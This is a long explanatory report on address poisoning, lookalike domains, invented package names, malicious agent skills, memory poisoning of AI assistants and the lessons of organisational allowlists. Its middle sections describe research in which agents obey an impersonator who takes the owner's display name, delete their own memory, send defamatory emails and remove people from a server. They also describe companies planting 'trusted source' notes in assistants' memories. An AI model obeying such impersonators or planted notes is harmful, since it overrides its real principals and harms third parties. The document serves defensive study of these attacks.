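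Address poisoning can be profitable even at this low success rate. An attempt cost about a dollar on Ethereum and a cent on Binance Smart Chain. One group spent $2.7 million on Ethereum transactions and received $29.0 million.

### The RMIT study

Dau and colleagues, most of them at RMIT University in Australia, studied Ethereum transactions from November 2022 to May 2025. They found about 56.4 million poisoning attempts, which led to 4,209 payments worth $166.31 million. Of these attempts, 37.7 million used fake tokens, 14.8 million used genuine tokens and 3.9 million used ether, Ethereum's own currency.

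The success rate and the mean loss follow directly:

- 56,363,713 attempts ÷ 4,209 payments ≈ 13,400 attempts per payment
- $166.31 million ÷ 4,209 payments ≈ $39,500 per payment

The mean is a poor guide to what a typical victim loses. A single payment of about $70 million makes up 42% of the total, and without it the mean falls to about $22,900. The median is below $1,000, since 2,377 payments were under that amount and only 1,832 reached it. The smaller payments total about $0.5 million, or roughly $200 each.

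### Why the totals differ

The RMIT study found about a fifth as many attempts as the Carnegie Mellon study but twice the losses, though the two teams counted different things.

| | Tsuchiya and colleagues | Dau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2022 to June 2024 | November 2022 to May 2025 |
| Blockchains | Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain | Ethereum |
| Currencies in which they counted losses | Main stablecoins | Ether and 100 leading tokens |
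| Characters that had to match | First three and last four | First three and last three |
| Attempts | 270.1 million | 56.4 million |
| Payments to a lookalike | 6,633 | 4,209 |
| Total sent | $83.8 million | $166.3 million |

The Carnegie Mellon study's total is higher than the RMIT study's only because of attempts on Binance Smart Chain. For Ethereum, the Carnegie Mellon study counted 17.4 million attempts, well below the count in the RMIT study, which covered more currencies and a later period. Binance Smart Chain adds little to the losses because the payments there were small.

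The choice of currencies explains most of the difference in losses. On Ethereum alone, Tsuchiya and colleagues' total is $79.3 million and the RMIT total is $166.3 million, a gap of $87 million. Tsuchiya and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the $70 million payment because it was in a token that isn't a stablecoin. They also left out payments in ether, which add about $12 million to the RMIT total. Together these account for about $82 million of the gap, and the rest comes from the different periods, the other tokens and smaller differences in method.

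The matching rule probably has very little effect on how many attempts are found. When Tsuchiya and colleagues relaxed theirs to three characters at each end for a sample of the data, they found only 0.36% more attempts.

They also compared their results with *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack* (2024), by Shixuan Guan and Kai Li. Over the same period, the two methods found losses of $76.81 million and $76.79 million. The earlier study's summary gives about $90 million in confirmed losses, so the comparison presumably covers only some of them. The close agreement suggests that these detection methods are reliable and that the headline totals differ mainly because of what each team chose to include.

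All three studies ended before an upgrade in December 2025 that made Ethereum transactions cheaper. Blockaid's *Address Poisoning* cites the data company Coin Metrics, which found that tiny stablecoin transfers rose from 3–5% of all Ethereum transactions to 10–15% after the upgrade. One attacker sent about three million of them for $5,175, less than a fifth of a cent each. Blockaid sells protection against such attacks, but Citi's analysts raised a similar concern in January 2026. According to VnExpress' *Ví tiền số ngủ đông 11 năm thoát cú 'hack hụt'* (2026), they warned that much of Ethereum's growth consisted of transfers worth less than a dollar, and that address poisoning could account for a substantial part of the unusual activity. At these prices, attackers can profit with a much lower success rate than either university measured.

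Even before the upgrade, the forged records took up a noticeable share of the ledger. In *There Will Be Spam*, Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2026) examined Ethereum transactions that ran a program but changed nothing beyond deducting the fee. Between September 2023 and July 2025, address poisoning accounted for 53% of those that completed without an error.

### The losses of May 2024 and December 2025

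The $70 million payment was made in May 2024. The victim wanted to move 1,155 WBTC, a token that follows the price of bitcoin, and first sent 0.05 ether to the intended address, possibly as a test. A few minutes later, a lookalike address with the same first four and last six characters appeared in the victim's history. One of its records showed a transfer of zero ether, and another showed 0.05 of a fake token, copying the amount of the victim's first transfer. About an hour later, the victim sent all the WBTC to the lookalike address.

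The thief returned much of the stolen money. Protos' *Refund of $70M ‘address poisoning’ scam ongoing, over 50% returned* reports that repayments began about a week after the theft, following negotiations on the blockchain. When the article was published, the victim had received 14,500 ether, worth $43.5 million. Tsuchiya and colleagues cite a Cointelegraph article from the same month whose headline gives the amount returned as $71 million, so the victim seems to have recovered nearly everything.

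In 2023, another victim sent an attacker 20 million USDT, a stablecoin issued by Tether. Tether froze the attacker's address within an hour, so the attacker couldn't move the money. These two payments come to about $90 million. The RMIT total of $166.31 million is the amount victims sent, so thieves kept less than half of it.

Another victim lost almost 50 million USDT on December 19, 2025. According to ForkLog, the wallet had been active for two years and had received the money from the Binance exchange less than an hour earlier. The owner sent a test payment of 50 USDT to the correct address, then sent 49,999,950 USDT to a lookalike. Brave New Coin's *Crypto Trader Loses $50 Million in Address Poisoning Attack* (2025) reports that the victim offered a $1 million bounty.

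According to DL News, the thief exchanged the USDT for other currencies within 30 minutes, so Tether could no longer freeze the funds. Some of the proceeds then went through Tornado Cash, a service that makes payments hard to trace. None of these reports mentions any recovery.

Both victims had apparently made a test payment, as is commonly advised before sending a large sum. A test confirms that its own address is correct, but it doesn't protect someone who then copies a different address for the main payment. It also alerts attackers. Blockaid describes automated programs that watch for small test payments because a large one often follows.

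A wallet owner avoided this trap in November 2026. The wallet had sent nothing for nearly 11 years when its owner made a test payment of 0.05 ether. Lookalike addresses began to appear three minutes later, and one sent 43 tiny transfers. The owner still sent $4.6 million to the correct address 38 minutes after the test, which VnExpress credits to careful checking of the recipient's address.

### What wallets do about it

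Wallets could warn users about suspicious recipients, hide the planted records, or show more of each address. In *Ethereum Crypto Wallets under Address Poisoning*, Guan and Li (2025) tested to what extent 53 Ethereum wallets did these things.

The researchers created a victim's address, a genuine sender's address and a lookalike that matched the genuine sender's first four and last four characters. They sent real and poisoned transfers to the victim's address, then opened that address in each wallet. Seventeen wallets showed no transfers, mostly because they couldn't retrieve the data. The other 36 all shortened addresses and displayed at least one kind of poisoned transfer. Sixteen of them showed counterfeit transfers, which can copy the exact amount of a real payment.

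**Warnings.** Guan and Li then used each wallet to try to pay their own new lookalike address and a notorious one that the blockchain directory Etherscan had already marked as fraudulent.

| Wallet's response | Number of wallets |
|---|---|
| No warning for either address | 42 |
| Clear alert, but only for the address already marked as fraudulent | 3 |
| User must confirm a payment to an unknown address | 4 |
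| Reminder that the address is unknown, with no confirmation needed | 4 |

One of the three wallets with a clear alert also showed a reminder that the new lookalike address was unknown. No wallet flagged the address as a likely fraud.

The clear alerts rely on blocklists, which always lag behind new scams. *WalletProbe* (2025) tested wallets with addresses from various known scams, and 29 of the wallets gave no warning. Another seven recognised an average of only 8.56% of the addresses, and none that investigators had flagged in the previous two months. Address poisoning is particularly hard to catch with a blocklist because attackers use so many addresses; Tsuchiya and colleagues counted 50 million lookalikes.

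A wallet doesn't need a blocklist to warn that a recipient is unknown. The warning could be very useful to someone who believes they are paying a regular supplier, because it contradicts that belief. However, all of Guan and Li's poisoned transfers went from the lookalike address to the victim. They didn't test forged outgoing payments, which are much more common. If a wallet treats any address in the history as known, a forged outgoing payment could suppress the warning.

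Guan and Li tested software rather than people, so their results also don't show how many users would stop after a warning. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, which is a reason to doubt that many users would stop, particularly if the same warning appears for every legitimate new payee.

A wallet can leave suspicious transfers out of the history so that the user can't copy addresses from them. Many wallets already hide some of these transfers. Of the 36 wallets that displayed transfers, five showed tiny transfers but hid zero-value and counterfeit ones. Another wallet, Rabby, displayed most counterfeit transfers but labelled them as scams.

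Tiny transfers are the hardest to filter because they involve real money, and some are legitimate. Christin told CyLab that users get angry if a wallet hides a genuine transaction, so a filter has to be nearly perfect. Looking for similar addresses should work better than hiding everything below a certain amount. Tsuchiya and colleagues tested their detection method on addresses that Guan and Li had labelled. It found 97.2% of the lookalikes and flagged none of the genuine addresses. This is encouraging, but nobody has shown how much money such a filter would save in a working wallet.

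Developers could also stop strangers from recording zero-value transfers. They decided against changing the common token software because some existing programs depend on such transfers, according to Tsuchiya and colleagues.

Showing more characters of an address makes a lookalike easier to spot, but only for people who read them. Tsuchiya and colleagues found no strong overall link between how closely a lookalike matched and how often it succeeded, which suggests that many victims look only briefly. Attackers can also respond with closer matches. The closest in the study shared 20 of the 40 characters with the real address.

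Readable names would be easier to check than long strings. But they can expire, just as the domains on an ordinary allowlist can.

### What this means for a payee list

Software can easily compare all 40 characters of an address. Suppose the paper merchant asks the small firm to pay in stablecoins. The bookkeeper calls the merchant on a number the firm already had, confirms the full address and adds it to the office agent's payee list. Later, a lookalike appears in the firm's payment history and the agent copies it. The enforcement point compares the lookalike with the address on the list, finds a difference and refuses the payment. It would do so whether one character differed or 30, and whether or not anyone had reported the lookalike as fraudulent.

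If the firm fills its allowlist from its transaction history, the list may include the lookalike address, and an exact comparison will then approve it. The table shows which planted records would get a lookalike onto the list under each of four rules.

| Rule for adding a payee | Tiny transfer | Zero-value transfer | Counterfeit transfer | Earlier payment made by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any address in the history | Added | Added | Added | Added |
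| Any address the firm appears to have paid | Kept out | Added | Added | Added |
| Any address to which the firm has sent real money | Kept out | Kept out | Kept out | Added |
| Only addresses confirmed with the payee | Kept out | Kept out | Kept out | Kept out |

The second rule would let in most attempts, because about 88% of those in the RMIT data imitate outgoing payments. The third is much safer, provided the software can tell real tokens from fake ones and ignores transfers of zero. But after one mistaken payment to an attacker's address, it would keep approving payments there. Tsuchiya and colleagues describe a victim who sent $1.999 million to an attacker and then another $2 million within ten blocks, or about two minutes on Ethereum. The third rule would have added the lookalike address to the list after the first payment and approved the second.

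The fourth rule depends on how the bookkeeper confirms the address. An address on an invoice isn't independent evidence, since an attacker may have written the invoice. Reading out only the first and last few characters over the phone isn't enough either, because a lookalike address would match them. The screen used to manage the list should also show addresses in full. Otherwise someone reviewing the entries could mistake a lookalike for the merchant's address, just as wallet users do.

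CyLab recommends keeping a list of trusted addresses, as do Tsuchiya and colleagues, but neither measured how many losses such lists prevent. The main argument for them is that an exact comparison rejects lookalike addresses. It would have blocked those used in May 2024 and December 2025 if the owners had already listed the intended addresses and their wallets had enforced the list. However, both owners were sending a large sum soon after a test payment and may have been using the address for the first time. A list helps then only if the owner adds the address from its original source before the test. A waiting period before the first large payment would give the owner time to recheck the entry.

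The measured success rates don't apply to the firm's ordinary bank payments. A stranger who knows the firm's account number can usually send it a small sum, but can't easily add a false outgoing payment to the bank's records. A payee list built from outgoing bank payments would therefore keep out most planted records, but it would still include any fraudster the firm has already paid.

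## False trust in contacts, names and agent memory

People who copy a lookalike address from their payment history treat familiarity as proof of identity. A person or an agent can make the same mistake by recognising the name of a website, a piece of software or a colleague in a chat and not checking who is behind it. The name may also come from the agent's own memory, in a note that describes a company as trustworthy.

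### Lookalike domains

An attacker can imitate a company's website by registering a misspelling of its name, known as typosquatting, or the correct name with an extra word attached, known as combosquatting (*ClaimMirage*, 2026). Both produce a separate domain that has no connection to the company.

An exact comparison rejects both kinds of lookalike domain, just as it rejects a lookalike payment address. The danger is that someone will add a lookalike domain to the list by mistake. A bookkeeper might easily approve one that combines the accounting service's name with the word "invoices".

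Giving the decision to a language model may not solve this. *ClaimMirage* reports that claims in a domain name can change a model's judgement of whether the domain is a threat. In a demonstration for *MalURLBench* (2026), a popular web agent visited three real malicious sites with disguised addresses. The researchers picked sites that showed only advertisements and used one model, so the result shows that agents can be fooled by such addresses but not how often.

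### Package names that models invent

Coding models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register an invented name on a public registry and wait for a model to suggest it again, a technique called slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist at the time. A study of 2024 models had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. So the open model in Churilov's test had caught up with the commercial ones, but the best models had barely improved.

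All five models invented 104 names in common, so an attacker who registers one could reach users of several companies' models. More than half of the 104 differed by one character from the name of a real package. Outsiders can't register all of them, because the registries block some names and reserve others for particular organisations.

Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 package names the models invented, or about 1%. At least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov doesn't assume the others were malicious, since researchers and defenders also reserve such names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that attackers had previously used for malware, which the registries later removed.

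Churilov collected the answers in April 2026 from models that could not look anything up. An agent that searches the registry first would probably make fewer mistakes, but finding a package there doesn't prove it is the right one. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half the names that small local models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages.

An allowlist of websites can't stop an agent from downloading the wrong package, because allowing a registry allows every package on it. Preventing this requires an allowlist of individual packages.

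### Tool servers and skills

Developers often name an MCP server after the service it connects to, with "mcp" added before or after. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such additions. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages came from different developers. Most of these developers may be honest, since several people can write a connector for the same service, but a user can't tell from the name which package is official.

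Some registries also accept new servers without checking who submitted them, according to *MCP-38* (2026). It recommends tying each server's identity to a cryptographic key and clearly marking the servers that the registry has verified.

Agents can also load skills, which are written instructions for particular tasks. An agent chooses a skill by its name and short description, and reads the full instructions only afterwards. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that agents sometimes recommend skills that nobody has written, which gives attackers another set of names to register.

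*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed that 157 were malicious. A single attacker, who used a template to imitate known brands, accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity. The platforms removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

Attackers can also fake popularity, which an administrator might rely on when choosing skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes campaigns in which automated accounts downloaded malicious skills in bulk and left positive reviews. One malicious skill reached the top of its category before anyone noticed.

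### A stranger with the owner's name

For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead OpenClaw agents. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner who was supposed to have the final say over it.

One researcher asked an agent for sensitive information about other users, and the agent refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to the owner's and tried again in the same channel. The agent refused again because the researcher's permanent Discord account ID had not changed.

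The researcher then opened a new private channel under the owner's name. The agent had no record of the earlier conversation in that channel, so it relied on display name and tone and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings, change its name and reassign administrative access.

In a later test, a researcher used the same trick to make the agent send all its email contacts a false and defamatory warning about a named person. The warning may have been more believable because it came from an agent the recipients already knew.

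Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one of them succeeded by changing channels. The study therefore doesn't show how often such attempts work, but the successful one required no technical skill.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions so the agent can check it in every channel. They consider this only a partial fix, because other services may not offer a stable ID. Having ordinary software compare the IDs would also be safer than leaving this to the model, provided the software covers group chats too.

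Even a permanent ID shows only which account sent a message. In another test, a researcher emailed two agents and claimed an impostor had taken over their owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate, but they asked the owner's Discord account for confirmation and treated its reply as proof. A thief in control of the account would have given the same reply. Each agent also became more confident because the other agreed, although both relied on the same account. They rejected every other proof the sender offered, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have regained their trust.

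### Companies that ask to be remembered

Many AI assistants keep notes about their users between conversations so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. Outsiders can try to add their own notes. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were doing this to promote themselves, and called the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

The method uses a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page, or a similar link in an email. When someone clicks it, their assistant opens with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

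Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. They found more than 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All came from real businesses rather than criminals, and one business sold security products. Some prompts contained whole passages of marketing text for the assistant to store in its memory. One promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known website.

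The researchers traced the trend to free tools that help website owners add such buttons. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier compares the practice to search-engine optimisation and expects it to become "big business".

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the notes, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. The count may be far too low, because it leaves out buttons on web pages that the emails Microsoft examined didn't link to.

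According to Microsoft, Copilot now has several protections against prompt injection, including attempts to plant memories:

- filters for known attack patterns
- separation of the user's instructions from outside content
- continuous monitoring for new attacks
- settings that let users view and delete saved memories

Microsoft says several previously reported behaviours no longer work, but it gives no success rates from before or after the changes. Separating instructions from outside content may be especially difficult here, because text from the company behind the link arrives in the box where the user normally types. Microsoft also published searches that security teams can use to find these links in their organisation's email and Teams messages.

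A note that calls a website trustworthy can benefit people other than the site's owner. Microsoft points out that many of the sites have comment sections or forums. An assistant that trusts the whole site may give extra weight to whatever strangers post there, much as an allowlist entry for GitHub covers every GitHub user.

### How well planted memories work

Laboratory experiments show some of what Microsoft could not observe. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) gave six models documents with hidden text that tried to plant a false memory about the user. The researchers then started new conversations to see whether the memory had any effect.

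When the models managed their own memories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored false notes about the user's preferences or beliefs in 64.2% of tests, and GPT-5.5 did so in 99.8%. For notes meant to change how an agent acts, the rates were 6.5% and 91.5%.

When the later conversation was on a related topic, the whole attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of the preference tests and 3% to 66% of the action tests, depending on the model. On unrelated topics, it succeeded in at most 5% of tests. The planted notes worked best when they looked like useful background for the job.

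Companies with a "Summarize with AI" button may succeed much more or much less often than this. Pulipaka and colleagues used other models to refine their hidden text over many rounds. A simpler method that hid the instruction in a fake user review worked in only 4.2% of preference tests with GPT-5.5 and none with Sonnet, though it worked in 79% with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The companies' prompts were also simple, but they looked like requests from the user, which may have made assistants more likely to follow them.

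In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) measured how a note already in an agent's memory affects the sources it cites. Hagar asked six current models about the 2026 US midterm elections and gave them the same ten search results each time. In some trials, the memory included one sentence saying that the user liked to read a particular publisher, which made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A note about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect.

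An attempt to promote a brand can also backfire. In *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026), one of 40 documents about earbuds contained an instruction promoting a brand. With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini put the brand in its top two in 40% of trials, up from 17%, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 8%, down from 54%. Paeng warns that someone could exploit this to harm a competitor. The instruction was in a document rather than in memory, so the results may not apply to stored notes.

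### How a rumour becomes a fact

Memory can also create false trust without an attacker. Some products condense conversations into facts for the agent to use later, which can remove signs of doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two such products with a remark that Alice had been promoted to administrator. In every test, both products turned the remark into a plain statement that Alice was an administrator.

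An agent that handled access requests then gave Alice full administrator access, although she was only supposed to view files. When the false claim was put directly in the prompt as a plain statement, all five models that Kwon tested wrongly approved 81% of requests. They did the same when the claim cited a made-up official record. When the claim said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to between 0% and 40%. The models therefore responded more to how certain the claim sounded than to its source.

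Kwon recommends that memory products keep the original wording, including any expressions of doubt. This helps with honest misunderstandings but not with attackers, who can word their claims confidently.

Stored facts can also go out of date. Kwon tested cases in which Alice really had been an administrator but had lost the role in a conversation that the memory product never received. The agent wrongly approved 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. Salesforce's expired domain was a similar problem, but there the outdated information was on a list rather than in the agent's memory.

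Marking the memory as unverified reduced the errors but did not reliably prevent them. Telling the agent not to trust its memory stopped the wrong approvals, but the agent then referred every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct. Letting the agent check a staff directory worked best. The three models in that test made no wrong approvals and still granted legitimate requests. But the test directory was always accurate, and a real one would need someone to maintain it.

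False claims also spread within a single session. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) planted them in the session memory of agents built with different software. Those built with OpenClaw repeated the claims in 66.9% of responses, the lowest rate, compared with 92.8% for AutoGen. But the OpenClaw agents were also the least accurate without an attack, so they weren't necessarily better at spotting falsehoods.

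### Signals that are harder to forge

An administrator can compare signals of identity by asking what an outsider would have to do to fake each one.

| Signal | What an outsider needs to do | What even a genuine signal leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | Change a setting | Who the person is |
| Familiar-looking domain or package name | Register a similar name | Who runs the site or wrote the package |
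| Downloads and reviews | Run automated accounts | Whether the software is safe |
| Note in the agent's memory | Get the agent to read and store a sentence | Where the claim came from and whether it is still true |
| Permanent account ID | Take over the account | Who is using the account now |
| Digital signature | Steal or buy the signing key | Whether the signed content is safe |
| Confirmation through a separately known channel | Control that channel too, or deceive the person who answers | Whether the person's decision is wise |

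The first four require little from an attacker, but the last three require taking something that belongs to someone else or deceiving a person who knows the facts. A signature works only if the user already knows which key to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious package with their own key.

A separate channel helps only if the attacker can't control it as well. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies this test to agents, counting a confirmation as independent only if someone who has taken over the agent can't produce it. A "yes" in the agent's own chat fails the test, as does a one-time code that the agent can read. A passkey, a cryptographic key stored on a user's device, can pass if it is on the owner's phone, but not if it is on the computer where the agent runs.

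When an email announces a new bank account, the small firm may be able to verify the change by calling a number it already had. A number given in the email could connect the firm to the attacker, just as a request for confirmation sent to the stolen Discord account would reach whoever had taken it over.

### Remembered judgements and enforced entries

A note in an agent's memory that calls a source trusted works like an informal allowlist entry, but no enforcement point applies it, so it influences what the agent tries to do without changing what the agent can do. The note has an effect only when the software retrieves it and the model acts on it. In Pulipaka and colleagues' agent tests, the software retrieved planted notes for at least 94% of related tasks but at most 18% of unrelated ones.

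A note that calls a company "trusted" is also less precise than an entry on the office agent's payee list. The entry permits payments to one account, but the note doesn't specify whether the agent may quote the company, send it files or pay it, so the model has to decide.

Suppose a hostile invoice plants a note in the office agent's memory, saying that the cleaning company has changed banks and that someone has verified the new account. The agent tries to pay the new account, but the enforcement point checks only the payee list and blocks the payment. The agent might then tell the bookkeeper that the account is verified and ask to add it. If the bookkeeper agrees without calling the company, the fraudulent account goes on the payee list.

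A note in an agent's memory can do harm without changing any enforced list. In Agents of Chaos, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write rules for its Discord server and save a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later added a list of banned members. When the researcher asked the agent to enforce the bans, it removed people from the server. The agent already had permission to remove members, so nothing stopped it from applying a list that an outsider had written.

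An agent can safely remember how each supplier lays out its invoices, because a mistake there does little harm. The firm should keep lists of who may give orders or receive money where the agent cannot edit them, and the enforcement point should apply those lists without using the agent's notes.

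## What organisations' experience with allowlists shows

Long before they had AI agents, companies and governments used allowlists to decide which programs may run on an office computer, which sites may supply scripts to a web page, which connections may cross a firewall and whose email may skip the spam filter. Officials and academics have measured how well some of these lists work.

### Running an allowlist of programs

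Security staff use the term application control for an allowlist of the programs that may run on an organisation's computers. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), whose guidance on the subject dates from 2011, does not count a portal where staff can install approved programs or a web filter that stops people from downloading programs. Neither stops an unapproved program that is already on the computer from running. Similarly, a store of vetted tools for agents is an allowlist only if some software blocks all other tools.

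Sedgewick and colleagues describe two ways to draw up an allowlist. An organisation can start from a vendor's records of known good programs and add its own in-house software. It can also scan a clean computer, one that no employee has used, and list everything on it. If the computer isn't clean, any malware on it goes onto the list too.

The software should then run in audit mode, which lets every program run but keeps a record. Administrators use the record to find what they left off the allowlist. After that, they switch on enforcement for a few computers, deal with complaints, and extend it gradually.

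Most of the work comes after the allowlist is set up, because every update gives a program a new hash. Someone has to add the new hash so that people can keep working, and remove the old one so that an attacker can't run the old version and exploit its known flaws.

Most products offer a way around this. An administrator can name a "trusted updater", such as the program that installs security patches, and everything it installs goes onto the list automatically. Administrators can also trust a publisher, a user or a network folder. This saves a lot of work, but the administrator then judges only the source of a program rather than the program itself. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises a trusted source could compromise the allowlist and then the computers it protects.

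They recommend application control mainly for centrally managed computers that run the same programs from month to month. They consider it generally infeasible in homes and small offices, where nobody manages the computers centrally. Application control needs dedicated staff, much as antivirus software does in a large organisation. Users sometimes find the software and turn it off, so many products run in a stealth mode. This is expert advice from 2015 and isn't based on measurements, but the Australian government has since collected some.

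### The Australian government's figures

ASD surveys government bodies every year about the Essential Eight, a set of security measures that includes application control. Each body rates itself from 0 to 3 on each measure, and its overall level is its lowest rating. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) gives the share of bodies that reached level 2 or higher.

| Financial year | Application control | All eight measures |
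|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57% | 25% |
| 2023–24 | 36% | 15% |
| 2024–25 | 48% | 22% |

ASD doesn't publish a separate figure for each level, so the 52% below level 2 could include bodies that narrowly missed it and bodies with no application control.

The latest survey had 180 respondents, or 94% of those eligible. They included all 101 core departments and agencies, which have had to reach level 2 on all eight measures since July 2022. Only about 40 of the 180 respondents had reached that level on all eight. Even if all 40 were core agencies, about 60 core agencies were still below the required level three years after the rule took effect. About 86 respondents had reached level 2 for application control, so at least 14 core agencies missed the level on that measure.

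ASD raised the standard for level 2 in November 2023, so the fall in 2023–24 doesn't mean that agencies got worse at application control. Agencies now had to review their rules every year and apply a list of programs that Microsoft recommends blocking, which had previously been a requirement only for level 3. An agency that did neither dropped below level 2 even if nothing on its computers had changed. The size of the fall suggests that many agencies had a working list but were not checking it regularly, or had left known dangerous programs on it.

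These are self-assessments, and ASD can't easily verify them. It scans agencies' websites and email servers from the internet, but this can't show whether an office computer would block an unlisted program. ASD's specialists assessed only seven high-priority bodies that year. Respondents could also count a "compensating control", a different measure that gives equivalent protection. If agencies tend to rate themselves generously, fewer than 48% meet the standard.

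Part of the difficulty is outdated technology, which ASD found had made the Essential Eight harder to implement at 59% of the bodies. When asked for the main reason they still used it, 34% named a lack of dedicated funding and only 2% named a lack of skilled staff.

Later figures may be hard to compare with these. In October 2026, ASD launched a successor to the Essential Eight, called the Essentials, and is keeping both frameworks during the transition. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) reports that the new one gives organisations more freedom in how they achieve each result and has separate ratings for different areas. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, said that whether security works is a better question than whether an organisation ticked a box, but that someone has to answer it. Qualified assessors are scarce, especially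 for smaller companies.

### Attackers who use permitted programs

ASD tightened its rules partly because attackers were increasingly "living off the land", which means using programs already on the victim's computer. Application control makes this attractive because an intruder who can't run their own tools can look through the permitted ones. An ordinary operating system comes with many, and some can fetch files, run scripts or start other code because administrators need those functions.

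Most of these programs have a valid Microsoft signature, so an allowlist that trusts Microsoft as a publisher permits them. Microsoft publishes a recommended block list of the ones that can be used to get around application control. An organisation that applies it is adding a blocklist to its allowlist, and that blocklist covers only misuse that someone has already noticed.

According to Sedgewick and colleagues, some allowlisting products can check individual scripts, but others can only permit or block a whole scripting language. With the second kind, if the accounts department needs one script, the administrator has to permit every script in that language. Many Claude Code users have written similarly broad entries for Python. Most products also check only files on the disk, so a permitted program keeps its permission even if an attacker takes control of it while it is running.

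ASD's change of policy shows that it considers the problem serious, but ASD doesn't report how many intrusions involved permitted programs.

### Whether application control reduces intrusions

For years ASD told Australian organisations that four measures would have prevented at least 85% of the targeted intrusions it dealt with: application control, prompt updates to applications, prompt updates to operating systems, and limits on administrators' privileges. The figure has some credibility because it came from people who had investigated real attacks. But they judged afterwards what would have helped, and ASD was promoting the measures at the time. The figure also doesn't show how much application control would have achieved on its own.

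The annual reports don't show whether application control reduces incidents. Between 2023–24 and 2024–25, the share of bodies at level 2 or higher for application control rose by 12 percentage points, while the number of incidents that government bodies reported and ASD responded to went from 406 to 408. Only 35% of the bodies said they had reported at least half of their incidents to ASD, so a small change in willingness to report could hide a fall in attacks. Attackers may also have become more active. All seven of the other measures improved in the same year, which makes the effect of application control hard to isolate.

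A better test would compare bodies that have application control with similar bodies that don't, but ASD publishes only anonymous totals because naming weak bodies could invite attacks on them. Even with the full data, the comparison would be difficult, because a body that can spare staff to maintain an allowlist probably also installs updates faster and trains its employees better.

The case for application control therefore rests mostly on the reasoning that a program can't run if it isn't on the allowlist. Sedgewick and colleagues expect application control to stop most malware if it is properly configured. The argument is convincing for attacks that need a new program. It doesn't apply to attacks that use permitted programs or stolen passwords, and none of these figures shows what share of intrusions those attacks make up.

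### The breach at Bit9

Bit9 was an American company that sold application control software. In February 2013 it disclosed that intruders had entered its network and used one of its digital certificates to sign malware. Its customers' computers trusted software with Bit9's signature, so they would run the malware. The company said it knew of three affected customers. It also admitted that it had failed to install its own product on a handful of its computers.

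The customers may have chosen every other entry carefully, but they had no practical way to leave out the supplier, because the product had to run and update itself. Two years later, Sedgewick and colleagues warned about this kind of failure when they advised organisations to choose trusted parties with care.

Bit9's customers were probably still safer with the product than without it, since the attackers had to break into a security company first. But that one break-in gave them a way past the allowlists of many organisations. An agent vendor whose default list covers all its customers is in a similar position to Bit9, and so is any company whose service has to be on the list for the agent to work.

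### Allowlists on web pages

The largest measurements of allowlists cover Content Security Policies, which limit where a browser may load a page's scripts from. These policies are a second line of defence against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker exploits a bug in a website to insert their own script into its pages. If the policy works, the browser refuses to run that script.

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google searched about 100 billion pages and found Content Security Policies on 1,680,867 hosts. They checked automatically whether an attacker who had already found a scripting bug could get past each policy. Such an attacker could bypass 94.72% of the distinct policies. This figure counts each policy once, however many sites used it, so the share of websites at risk could be higher or lower.

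Some of the policies failed because they permitted scripts in ways unrelated to the list of sites. According to the researchers' summary of a later HITB conference talk, *We Broke all CSPs and You Won’t Believe What Happened Next!*, an attacker could bypass 75.81% of all policies because of something on the allowlist itself. This was mainly because popular sources of scripts also hosted material an attacker could misuse. When a website's owner listed a large, reputable domain for one file, the entry also allowed everything else there. Allowlists that let agents reach GitHub or Google Forms have the same weakness.

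Calzavara and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in the same year. According to *On the Content Security Policy Violations due to the Same-Origin Policy* (2016), they found typing errors and badly formed rules in many policies. Almost all the well-formed policies could still be bypassed, because their writers had misunderstood the policy language. Nearly 8% of the most popular sites had a policy at the time, so the policies came mostly from organisations with more technical staff than average.

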